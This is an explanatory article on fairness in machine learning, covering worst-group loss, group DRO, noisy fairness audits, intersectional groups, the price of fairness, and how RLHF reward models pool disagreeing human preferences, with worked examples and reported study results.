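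Somebody still has to set the standard, and resources may limit it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) considers people who are harmed by not being selected for something, such as follow-up care. If resources were unlimited, the simplest remedy would be to select everyone. With a fixed number of places, one group can gain places only if another loses some, so part of the conflict remains.

Another proposal keeps the equality requirement and adds a baseline for each group that its loss may not exceed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that this makes it impossible to level down the better-off group. But if everyone's baseline is their loss under P, the rule excludes Q as well as S, because Q raises the loss of 900 people from 1 to 2. A baseline taken from current practice can therefore protect existing advantages as well as prevent pointless harm.

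#### What defenders of equality answer

The philosophical levelling-down objection applies most directly to people who think equal outcomes are good in themselves. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, reply that fairness measures in machine learning have a different purpose. Theories of justice mostly concern individuals, and no real system gives every individual what these theories require. Comparing groups shows whether the system's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which may be a sign of structural injustice.

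They imagine six people, equally talented and motivated, who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one arrangement, members of two groups alternate from the lowest wage to the highest. In the other, the three lowest earners all belong to a marginalised group. The lowest wage is 10 euros either way, and leximin ranks the arrangements equally. Any other statistic that depends only on the list of wages is also the same for both. But the gap between the groups' average wages is 10 euros in the first arrangement and 30 in the second.

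This is a good defence of measuring gaps but a weaker one of training a model to close them. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality between groups still risks levelling down. They present minimum standards as an alternative for people who don't think differences above the minimum are unjust.

Hertweck and colleagues also warn against comparing only group averages. Suppose people need 10 units of food to survive. In one group, 95% of people have 10.1 units and the rest have none, for an average of about 9.6. In another, 95% have 9.9 units and the rest have 20, for an average of about 10.4. The second group has the higher average, but almost everyone in it starves. Comparing the percentage of each group that has enough would avoid this mistake. If the concern is for the worst off, Hertweck and colleagues suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group.

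A defender of equality constraints could also argue that if a company can't sell a product that works better for the majority, it has a reason to improve the product for everyone else. That might justify a temporary loss of quality in a music recommender, but it's much harder to accept in cancer screening, where patients would get less accurate results while the company looked for better data.

### How chance picks the worst group

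Whichever measure a designer uses, each group's value is estimated from a limited sample. Suppose an auditor tests a system on twenty groups of 100 people, and the true error rate is 10% in every group. By chance alone, the worst observed rate will average about 15.9% and the best about 4.8%. The auditor would typically report a gap of about 11 percentage points where none exists.

Larger samples reduce the problem. With 1,000 people in each group, the worst observed rate averages about 11.8%. Dividing people into more groups makes the problem worse, so the worst-group figures from two audits may not be comparable if one used finer groups than the other.

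Chance can also hide a real problem. If one of the twenty groups has a true error rate of 20% and the others stay at 10%, another group will have an observed error rate at least as high about one time in five. Training on the observed losses would then give extra weight to the wrong group.

#### Three remedies

An auditor can use half the data to find the group that looks worst and the other half to measure its error rate. In the example where every group's true rate is 10%, the second measurement will average 10%. But the group that looked worst may not actually be the worst, so this method tends to understate the highest true rate. Halving the sample also makes each estimate's standard error about 40% larger.

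Another remedy is to report a range for each group. With twenty groups, each range has to be wide to keep the chance that any of them misses its group's true error rate at about 5%. For a group of 100 people with an observed error rate of 16%, the range is roughly 5% to 27%, so the true rate could still be 10%.

A designer who acts only when the bottom of a group's range is above some limit will seldom help small groups, because their ranges are so wide. Judging groups by the top of the range gives small groups more attention, as Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment does in group DRO, but some of that attention will go to groups that are doing well.

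The third remedy is to pool information by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average. The noisier a group's observed rate, the further its estimate moves. If the groups' true rates vary about as much as chance alone makes the observed rates vary, the best estimate is about halfway between the group's observed rate and the overall average. With an overall average of 10%, an observed rate of 16% becomes 13%. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average but can hide the group that most needs help. If one group's true rate is 20%, its adjusted estimate will average about 15%.

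These problems also affect designers who choose training settings by the worst-group loss on validation data. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows that the size of the smallest groups limits the guarantee for this procedure. One changed example can move the average loss of a group of 50 people a hundred times as far as that of a group of 5,000, so a large dataset does little to strengthen the guarantee if one group is tiny.

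### Intersecting groups

A system can look fair when groups are compared by one characteristic at a time, yet make more errors for people with certain combinations of characteristics. Suppose there are equal numbers of older men, older women, younger men and younger women, and a system makes errors for 20% of older men, 20% of younger women and none of the others. The error rate is then 10% for men, women, older people and younger people, so separate tables for age and sex would show no gap.

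Checking every combination solves this problem but divides the data into very small groups. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and three regions make 120 combinations. A sample of 2,000 people would have about 17 in each on average, and some combinations would probably have none. Compared with twenty groups of 100, the smaller groups make each range about two and a half times as wide, and allowing for more comparisons widens it by about another 17%.

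Pooling can help if the characteristics have separate effects. An auditor might then estimate the error rate for older women from the rates for older people and for women. But in the example above, that estimate would be 10% for every combination, so the auditor would miss the failure.

Auditors often leave out the smallest groups because their figures are unreliable. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) excludes groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Tomar also notes that New York City's rules for audits of automated hiring tools require results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but allow auditors to exclude categories below 2% of the data. If an auditor applied that threshold to the four-system table, the results would omit the ten people who lose 40 each under P. P would then have the same worst-group loss as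 Q and a lower mean loss.

Rare conditions cause the same difficulty. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about seven of them.

### An audit with missing labels

Tomar's study shows how much an audit's conclusions depend on the measure and on chance. It used US census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment, and compared ERM with four methods for reducing bias. The groups were defined by race, sex and combinations of the two. Tomar ran the audit with complete labels and again after hiding some or all of them from the methods, for 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run).

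One of the four methods enforces equalised odds by setting a different decision threshold for each group. It reduced the gap between intersecting groups by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with ERM.

| Measure | Whole population | Worst intersecting group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 | 3.2 |

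Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on people whose correct answer is no. If the correct answer is no for 90% of people, a model that always says no has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The threshold method is designed for high balanced accuracy and the others for high plain accuracy, so the threshold method's drop in accuracy looks larger when measured by plain accuracy.

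The worst group did not lose more than the population as a whole on either measure. That suggests the method levelled down instead of transferring harm to one group, which its design helps to explain. Each group has its own set of achievable trade-offs between correct and mistaken approvals, but equalised odds requires the same trade-off for every group. The method therefore can't do better for anyone than the data allow for the group that is hardest to predict.

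The worst group before the change may not be the worst group afterwards, so Tomar also followed each group separately. In plain accuracy, the hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 points more than the population. Much of that gap could be due to chance, since two ordinary ERM runs that differed only in their seed produced a gap of 5.6 points. In balanced accuracy, the threshold method's gap was 5.6 points, smaller than the 6.2 points from changing the seed.

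Another result shrank in the same way. When the threshold method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, 94% of the time it made things worse for at least one group defined by both, compared with 55% when only the seed changed. But in almost all of these cases, the model lost so much accuracy that it would have failed the audit's own rules. Among the 1.7% that passed, the figure was 62%, too close to 55% to distinguish from it. The worst-off group still changed more often than chance would explain, in 73% of the cases where the method had done harm, compared with 58% between seeds.

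Hiding labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the whole audit with complete labels and a new seed, which changed it in 54%. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60% of comparisons, largely because two of the methods then produced the same model as ERM and the audit broke the tie alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced this to 44%.

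These comparisons may overstate the effect of chance, because a new seed also changed which people were in the sample. They also don't show that an audit can work without demographic data. Tomar hid demographic labels from the training methods but used complete labels to evaluate every model, which an auditor with incomplete records couldn't do.

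## What protecting the worst-off costs everyone else

ERM gives the lowest mean loss that a model can reach on its training population, so optimising any other statistic either matches that mean or raises it. Any increase is the trade-off for protecting the worst-off. In the two-group example, ERM gives −0.8 and group DRO gives 0, but a designer can also choose any value in between.

| Answer | Majority loss | Minority loss | Mean loss | Share of full cost | Share of full protection |
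|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (ERM) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.40 | 6% | 30% |
| −0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.52 | 25% | 57% |
| −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 56% | 80% |
| 0 (group DRO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Going to 0 raises the mean loss by 0.64 and lowers the minority's loss by 2.24. Stopping at −0.4 raises the mean loss by only a quarter as much, while achieving more than half of the reduction in the minority's loss. Each unit of reduction in the minority's loss raises the mean loss about eleven times as much between −0.2 and 0 as between −0.8 and −0.6.

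The mean rises by less than the majority's loss does, because the minority's gain offsets part of the increase. At −0.4, each majority member loses nine times as much as under ERM, though still far less than each minority member does.

### When the first steps are cheap

A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small move away from the answer that minimizes the mean loss raises the mean very little. Moving the answer a distance $d$ from −0.8 toward the minority's best answer raises the mean by $d^2$ and lowers the minority's loss by $3.6d-d^2$. If $d$ is 0.1, the mean rises by 0.01 and the minority's loss falls by 0.35.

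The same thing happens whenever the mean loss is smooth around its lowest point, the model can move in every direction from there, and some move would still reduce the minority's loss. It doesn't happen when the loss is plain distance. The ERM solution is then −1, and moving towards 0 adds 0.8 to the mean loss for each unit it takes off the minority's loss, so a quarter of the total increase in the mean gives a quarter of the total reduction for the minority.

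Protecting the worst-off group as much as possible can raise the average loss. If each group's loss is convex, accepting a quarter of that increase always gives at least a quarter of the protection. The same holds if the company can choose at random between models, as long as we count expected losses. A company choosing one system from a short list has no such guarantee, nor does an engineer training a neural network.

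### How bad the trade can get

The ratio of group DRO's mean loss to ERM's has no upper limit. If the minority were 1% of the population, ERM's mean loss would be about 0.04 and group DRO's would still be 1, about 25 times as high.

For benefits there is a limit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price as the share of the total benefit that a fair choice gives up:

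$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{largest possible total}-\text{total under the fair choice}}{\text{largest possible total}}$$

Their main fair choice is the max-min one, which is leximin applied to benefits. They assume that benefits are bounded and never negative, and that everyone's highest possible benefit is the same. They also assume that the achievable combinations form a convex set, so that any blend of two achievable combinations is achievable too. With $n$ people, the price is then at most:

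$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

For three people, this limit is 25%, and a small computer network can reach it. Suppose two cables can each carry one unit of data. Ann needs only the first cable, Bob needs only the second, and Carol needs both. The largest total is 2, with one unit each for Ann and Bob and nothing for Carol. The max-min choice gives everyone half a unit, for a total of 1.5, which is 25% less. The total falls because each unit for Carol uses capacity that could have carried one unit for Ann and one for Bob.

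Bertsimas and colleagues also bound the price of proportional fairness, which maximises the geometric mean of the benefits.

| People | Highest price, max-min | Highest price, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

For large populations these limits rule out very little, and the actual reduction in total benefit can be much smaller than they allow. Take ten people from the two-group example, nine who need −1 and one who needs +1, and subtract each person's loss from a ceiling of 4 to get a benefit. The total benefit is 36.4 under ERM and 30 under group DRO, a reduction of 18%, while the bound for ten people is 67%. A higher ceiling would make the percentage smaller without changing anyone's loss.

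When the set of achievable benefits isn't convex, protecting the worst-off can lose almost 100% of the total benefit, even with only two people. Suppose a planner can either give everything to one person, who gets a benefit of 1, or split it so that each person gets 0.01. The max-min rule chooses the split, which loses 98% of the total. Tossing a coin for the whole prize would give each person an expected benefit of 0.5 without reducing the total. Allowing such lotteries is one way to make the set convex.

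When people's highest possible benefits differ, the max-min choice maximizes the smallest fraction of their own maximum that anyone gets, and the price of fairness can be higher. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives the exact worst-case price for these cases and for proportional fairness with any number of people.

The comparison with the largest total can be misleading if nobody would accept the option that produces it. Bertsimas and colleagues describe decades of research on flight schedules that would minimise the total cost of delays in the United States. Most of these schedules remain unused, apparently because they would leave some airlines worse off.

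### Where the conflict comes from

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out when groups have to compete at all. Suppose a model predicts the probability of an outcome $y$ from a person's features $x$, and the designer puts weight $\mu_a$ on group $a$. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the best prediction is:

$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)\,p(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)}$$

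Here $p(x\mid a)$ is how common those features are in the group, and $p(y\mid x,a)$ is the true probability of the outcome for members who have them. The prediction is therefore a weighted average of the groups' true probabilities.

For example, two groups might have the same symptoms equally often, but 20% of people with those symptoms in one group have a disease, compared with 60% in the other. If the first group has 90% of the weight, the model predicts a 24% chance of disease for everyone with those symptoms. With equal weights, it predicts 40%.

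The conflict disappears if the symptoms mean the same thing in both groups, because every weighting then gives the same prediction. It also disappears if another feature, such as a blood marker, identifies a patient's group, because the model can then predict 20% for one group and 60% for the other. Some groups may still have higher losses than others, but no reweighting would reduce those losses.

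In the two-group example, the groups need opposite answers and the model can't distinguish them, so the example fails both tests. Waterbirds passes because the bird alone determines the right answer, and early-stopped group DRO reduced average accuracy only slightly on that dataset.

With limited data or a small model, improving results for one group can worsen them for another, even when the formula implies no such conflict. A model trained on 56 images of waterbirds on land may not have learned enough about them, and a small network may have to use its capacity on the most common cases. More data or a larger model can remove this conflict.

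### What experiments have found

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM and for a method that minimises worst-group loss. The first two rows come from Martinez and colleagues and the others from Park and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM, average | Robust, average | ERM, worst group | Robust, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths | 89.5 | 76.2 | 19.0 | 72.6 |
| Income (Adult) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
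| CelebA | 95.1 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.1 | 88.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 |

The largest loss of average accuracy came in the intensive-care experiment, where the model read clinical notes and predicted whether a patient would die. Martinez and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. The groups ranged in size from 0.4% to 57% of patients. ERM predicted correctly for only 19% of its worst-off group. The robust method raised this figure by 54 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 13.

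The last gains for the worst group also lower the average the most per point, as in the two-group example. Sampling the eight groups equally often gave 79.4% on average and 66.8% for the worst group. The robust method raised the worst group's figure by another 5.8 points and lowered the average by 3.2, so the average fell more than twice as much for each point gained as it had in the step to equal sampling.

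On a skin-lesion dataset, Martinez and colleagues used the seven diagnoses as groups and measured loss with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Equal sampling lowered the worst group's loss from 1.38 to 0.64 and raised the mean from 0.31 to 0.41. Compared with equal sampling, the robust method lowered the worst group's loss by only another 0.08, to 0.56, and raised the mean by the same amount, to 0.49.

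On the income data, the robust method did almost no harm to everyone else, but it also did almost nothing for the worst-off group. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper introducing a fairness toolkit, describes other cases in which ERM already has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so robust training finds a model indistinguishable from the ERM one. Little measured harm to everyone else is therefore good news only if the worst-off group has gained.

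#### When the average improves too

In the Waterbirds row, the robust method improved the average as well. This can happen because ERM minimises the mean loss only for the mix of groups in its training data. In the two-group example, if the minority grew from 10% to more than 30% of users, group DRO's answer of 0 would have a lower mean loss than ERM's answer of −0.8. Group DRO may therefore raise the mean loss on the original population but lower it if the population changes enough.

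The measured drop in average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted in testing. Jo and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which favors ERM. When the groups in the intensive-care experiment are weighted equally, the robust method has the higher average accuracy instead, at 78.3% compared with 61.9% for ERM.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tests a method on a version of the Adult income data in which people's education differs between training and testing. The method had the best average accuracy (71.5%) and worst-group accuracy (61.3%) of those compared. But that average is far below the 84.7% that Martinez and colleagues got with ERM without such a shift, so we can't infer much from it about how much average accuracy the method would lose in a stable population.

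Other recent results vary even between versions of one dataset. Delzer and Bender found that on one version of the artificial squares, group DRO corrected about half the errors on small groups but made the model less accurate on the large ones. On another version, it corrected many errors while accuracy on the large groups stayed high. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, raising the weight on the worst-off group helped that group at first and then made little difference, while overall error stayed fairly stable. The researchers used a weight of only 0.05 in their main experiments.

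### A large test on hospital records

Most of these datasets contain a known shortcut or a very rare outcome, so robust training had an obvious problem to correct. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers ordinary clinical predictions instead. Three of its five tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, and readmission within 30 days, using records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals. The other two used intensive-care databases with about 21,000 and 31,000 patients.

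For each task, the researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ERM on everyone's data with training separate models for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing among trained models by their worst-group results, and five forms of group DRO. They scored each model on loss, calibration (how well predicted risks match actual ones) and AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

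The alternatives rarely beat ERM, whether overall, for the worst-off group or for any other group. The exceptions were mostly improvements in calibration. When predicting deaths at Stanford, for example, equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, and separate models helped the two youngest age groups.

Group DRO sometimes did harm with no benefit. When patients were grouped by age, it made predictions of death worse, especially for younger patients. This may be partly because it compared groups by raw loss, which under ERM was generally higher in groups with higher death rates. Only 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. Training on raw loss therefore puts more weight on the oldest patients, even if the model can't do much better for them. Of the five forms of group DRO, the one that adjusted for how common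 the outcome was in each group did the least harm.

Martinez and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with these, also predicted deaths using the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, but they defined groups differently. They put patients who died in separate groups from survivors, and ERM failed to predict many of those deaths. Their method can help such groups by predicting death more often, which produces more false alarms among survivors. Pfohl and colleagues used only demographic groups, each containing both survivors and patients who died. Raising every predicted risk wouldn't improve the AUC for any of those groups.

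The study used large datasets and flexible models and examined one characteristic at a time. Robust training might help more with small datasets, simpler models or extremely unequal groups. Some groups were also too small for a precise result. For example, the AUC for predicting death among patients aged 18 to 29 at Stanford could plausibly have been from 0.64 to 0.80.

### Collecting different data

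Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ERM for a particular group may require more patients from that group or measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. More patients help when the training data include too few people from a group for the model to learn its pattern, but not when the groups conflict. In the two-group example, sampling equal numbers from each group would only make ERM give the same answer as group DRO, whereas a new measurement might distinguish the groups.

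When more examples would help, a designer doesn't need to collect equal numbers from every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a mathematical model with one reliable feature, one shortcut and four groups. They calculated accuracy, counting the groups equally, for 117,649 mixes of training data. A perfectly balanced mix gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, including some that were far from balanced, gave at least 91.8%.

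Pan and colleagues also calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest from any starting point, which is often not a move towards balance. To use the calculation, a designer needs group labels and an estimate of how easily a model can detect the reliable feature and the shortcut. The calculation assumes bell-shaped features and a linear classifier, but they found that using it also helped on real image and text data for some starting mixes. It maximises average accuracy across groups, though they report that targeting the worst group leads to similar choices.

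### Telling people apart

A company can also train a separate model for each group and route people to the right one. Cousins and colleagues describe a measure of what groups lose by sharing a model, the "cost of coupling", which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a given population it compares two totals:

$$\min_h\sum_i L_i(h)\;-\;\sum_i\min_h L_i(h)$$

The left-hand total is the lowest sum of group losses that one shared model can achieve, and the right-hand total is the sum when each group has its own best model. For the two groups, the totals are 2 and 0. The full definition takes the largest difference between the totals over all possible populations.

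Unlike group DRO, routing requires the company to know each person's group when that person uses the system. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, note that using a characteristic such as race as an input can be illegal in credit and insurance. Separate models also require groups that don't overlap, so a company with one model for women and another for older people would have to decide which one an older woman gets.

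Routing mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose a router sends 10% of each group to the wrong model. Both groups then have an average loss of 0.4, which is a large improvement for the minority and puts the overall mean slightly above ERM's 0.36. But each person sent to the wrong model has a loss of 4, higher than anyone's loss under ERM.

A small group may also have too little data for a model of its own. A compromise is to train a model on everyone and then adapt it to each group. *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning*, a 2022 study of kidney injury, did this for 20 groups of high-risk hospital patients. Many of the factors that predicted kidney injury in patients generally were much less informative within these groups. Using the same 20 factors, the adapted models did modestly better across the groups than the general model, with an AUC of 0.65 compared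 with 0.61.

Another compromise is to give each group its own version of only part of the model, as Konti and colleagues did with their shared predictor for patients who had taken different tests. They note that hospitals have to monitor and maintain every separate model they use. Their design's worst-group loss was up to 79% lower than that of rival methods, with up to 18 times fewer parameters. The gains were largest where some groups' outcomes were harder to predict than others', or where a group's data alone couldn't produce a good model.

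### Capping the worst group's loss

If none of these remedies is available, a designer can still choose where to stop between ERM and group DRO. Diana and colleagues minimise the mean loss subject to a cap $\gamma$ on every group's loss:

$$\min_h\ \sum_k p_kL_k(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_k(h)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every group } k$$

Here $p_k$ is a group's share of the population. This is the rule Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students liked best, applied to groups. In the two-group example, a cap of 1.96 gives −0.4.

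The algorithm gives each group a weight of $p_k+\lambda_k$, where the extra weight $\lambda_k$ starts at zero. After each round of training, $\lambda_k$ rises if the group's loss is above the cap and falls if the loss is below it, but never drops below zero. With a cap of 1.96, the minority's extra weight settles at about 0.29, raising its total weight from 0.1 to about 0.39.

The extra weight also shows how quickly the mean rises as the designer lowers the cap. At a cap of 1.96, a small reduction raises the mean at a rate of about 0.29 per unit. At a cap of 1, the rate is 0.8. The designer can therefore see when further protection would raise the mean steeply, without training a model for every possible cap.

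Diana and colleagues used the COMPAS reoffending data to measure how overall error changed when they capped each group's false-positive rate, the percentage of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. In the model with the lowest overall error, the worst-off group's rate was about 37%. Capping the rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%. Lowering the cap to zero raised the error to 44%, and a model can reach zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend. These figures come from the training data, so the rates for new people could be higher.

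On the same dataset, minimising the worst group's error left that group with an error of about 32.5%, while some groups had errors as low as 29.5%. Forcing all groups to have equal errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%, so this form of levelling down hurt even the worst-off.

Some model must be able to meet the cap on each group's loss, which the designer can check by first finding the lowest possible worst-group loss. Using a cap also requires group labels for training and enough data from the smallest group to tell whether its loss is under the cap. The algorithm's guarantee applies when the training step finds the best model for any set of weights. This is realistic for linear regression but not guaranteed for neural networks.

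Even the guaranteed version chooses at random among the models it trained. The cap holds on average over that choice, and two identical loan applicants could get different decisions. A bank that can't accept this would have to pick a single model and check each group's loss again.

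## Combining people's preferences in reward models

Developers who train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often choose an aggregation statistic, the average, without noticing. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and pool the answers. They then fit a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the replies people preferred, and train the chatbot to earn high scores. The averaging happens when they fit one reward model to everyone's answers.

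### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards for the two:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

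Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the judgements and prefers A with probability $p_u$. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the single reward model that best fits the pooled judgements predicts:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u$$

This is the mean of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the judgements. People who label more pairs therefore count more, and users who never label anything don't count.

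For example, 80% of labellers might slightly prefer A, with a reward difference of 1, while 20% strongly prefer B, with a difference of 5. The majority picks A 73.1% of the time and the minority picks it 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins 58.6% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.35 higher than B. If we treat the reward differences as utilities and add them up, B is better, because 20% × 5 is more than 80% × 1.

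| Majority prefers A by | Minority prefers B by | Judgements for A | Pooled reward favours | Majority vote favours | Total utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 58.6% | A | A | B |
| 1 | 50 | 58.5% | A | A | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 49.9% | B | A | B |

So the pooled reward isn't a sum of utilities, because making the minority's preference ten times as strong hardly changes the result. The minority was already picking B almost every time. The pooled reward isn't a vote of the labellers either, because B wins when the majority's preference weakens from 1 to 0.5, even though 80% of people still prefer A.

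Training on the scores can then magnify a narrow lead. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. Optimal training under this penalty multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is A's reward minus B's. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.35 for A means the trained chatbot gives A 97% of the time.

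If the model instead chooses between replies at the rates its fitted rewards imply, pooling resembles a lottery. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that everyone's expected welfare is then the same as if, for each question, someone drew a labeller at random and followed that person's choice. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the questions are the same in training and in use. In the example, this lottery gives A 58.6% of the time.

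### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that when developers pool people's judgements and the differences between replies follow a bell-shaped distribution, the reward model learns a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the people who are surest of what they want count least. Someone who picks A 73.1% of the time has a variance of 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197. Someone who picks B 99.3% of the time has a variance of about 0.0066, a thirtieth as much.

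They fix this by changing the loss function. Ordinary fitting adjusts the model to match the percentage of judgements that favour each reply, while the sign estimator adjusts it only to score the more popular reply in each pair higher, whatever the size of its lead. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the more popular reply in every pair also has the higher average utility. The method needs no information about who made which judgement.

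Aouad and colleagues tested this on 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies, using 200 simulated people based on survey answers from real Americans. They represented preferences as directions in a space of features. The ordinary reward model was 63° away from the true average direction, and the sign estimator was 41° away. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the average preference from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric.

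The sign estimator wouldn't help the minority in the example, where preferences are far from symmetric. Most judgements favour A, so the estimator scores A higher, just as the ordinary model does. Even when it works perfectly, it recovers the mean utility, which can still leave a small group badly served.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to protect such groups. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Suppose group $u$'s probability of preferring a reply differs from some other group's by $\epsilon$ more than any third group's does. The pooled prediction must then differ from group $u$'s real preference by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the difference between them, which is 72 percentage points in the example. The pooled prediction is off by 58 points for the minority and 14 for the majority.

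From this they derive a minimum amount of reward that the group loses compared with having a chatbot trained for it alone. The minimum grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The result assumes Bradley–Terry choices, rewards that are linear in features of limited size, unlimited data and the usual penalty for departing from the original chatbot. "Impossibility" is a strong word for it, because people who want different replies can't all get their ideal from one chatbot, whatever method its developers use. That includes the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose:

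1. Choose a number of groups and start with a rough reward model for each.
2. Assign every labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the labellers assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM).
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current chatbot, train the chatbot briefly to raise that reward, and repeat.

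The objective is:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward for its replies, and the KL term measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Apart from the KL penalty, this is group DRO with rewards in place of losses.

#### The experiments

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% who liked positive reviews and a minority of 20% who liked short ones. Using a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The groups hardly conflicted, though, because neither cared about the trait the other preferred.

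A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating labellers from two groups. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group came to outnumber the other.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one ratio was enough to make the reward model worse than a coin toss for the minority. EM sorted all the labellers correctly after four rounds. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge how often each trained chatbot beat the original by each group's standards. They repeated this for three pairs of groups.

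| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from equal groups of 30 labellers each, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column. Its advantage there is two to eight points for the second group in each pair. The test had only 50 prompts, so some of that advantage may be chance. The large differences in the last column mostly show how much worse a single reward model does when the data are unbalanced.

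EM may also be less reliable when people don't fall into neat groups. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, sorting people into two groups gave a better estimate of the average preference than ordinary pooling, but results worsened with three or five groups. The sign estimator did better than all of these.

### What later methods changed

MaxMin-RLHF trains several reward models and then a chatbot. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) skip the reward models in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Their version minimises the loss of the worst-off group by adjusting the groups' weights gradually, much as group DRO does. It also adds the group's name to each prompt, so the chatbot can give different groups different answers.

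Researchers used a group-robust method to train a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the worst-off country's loss and narrowed the differences between countries. In a synthetic test with two equally large groups that had different preferences, weighting the groups by size could not help, but the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

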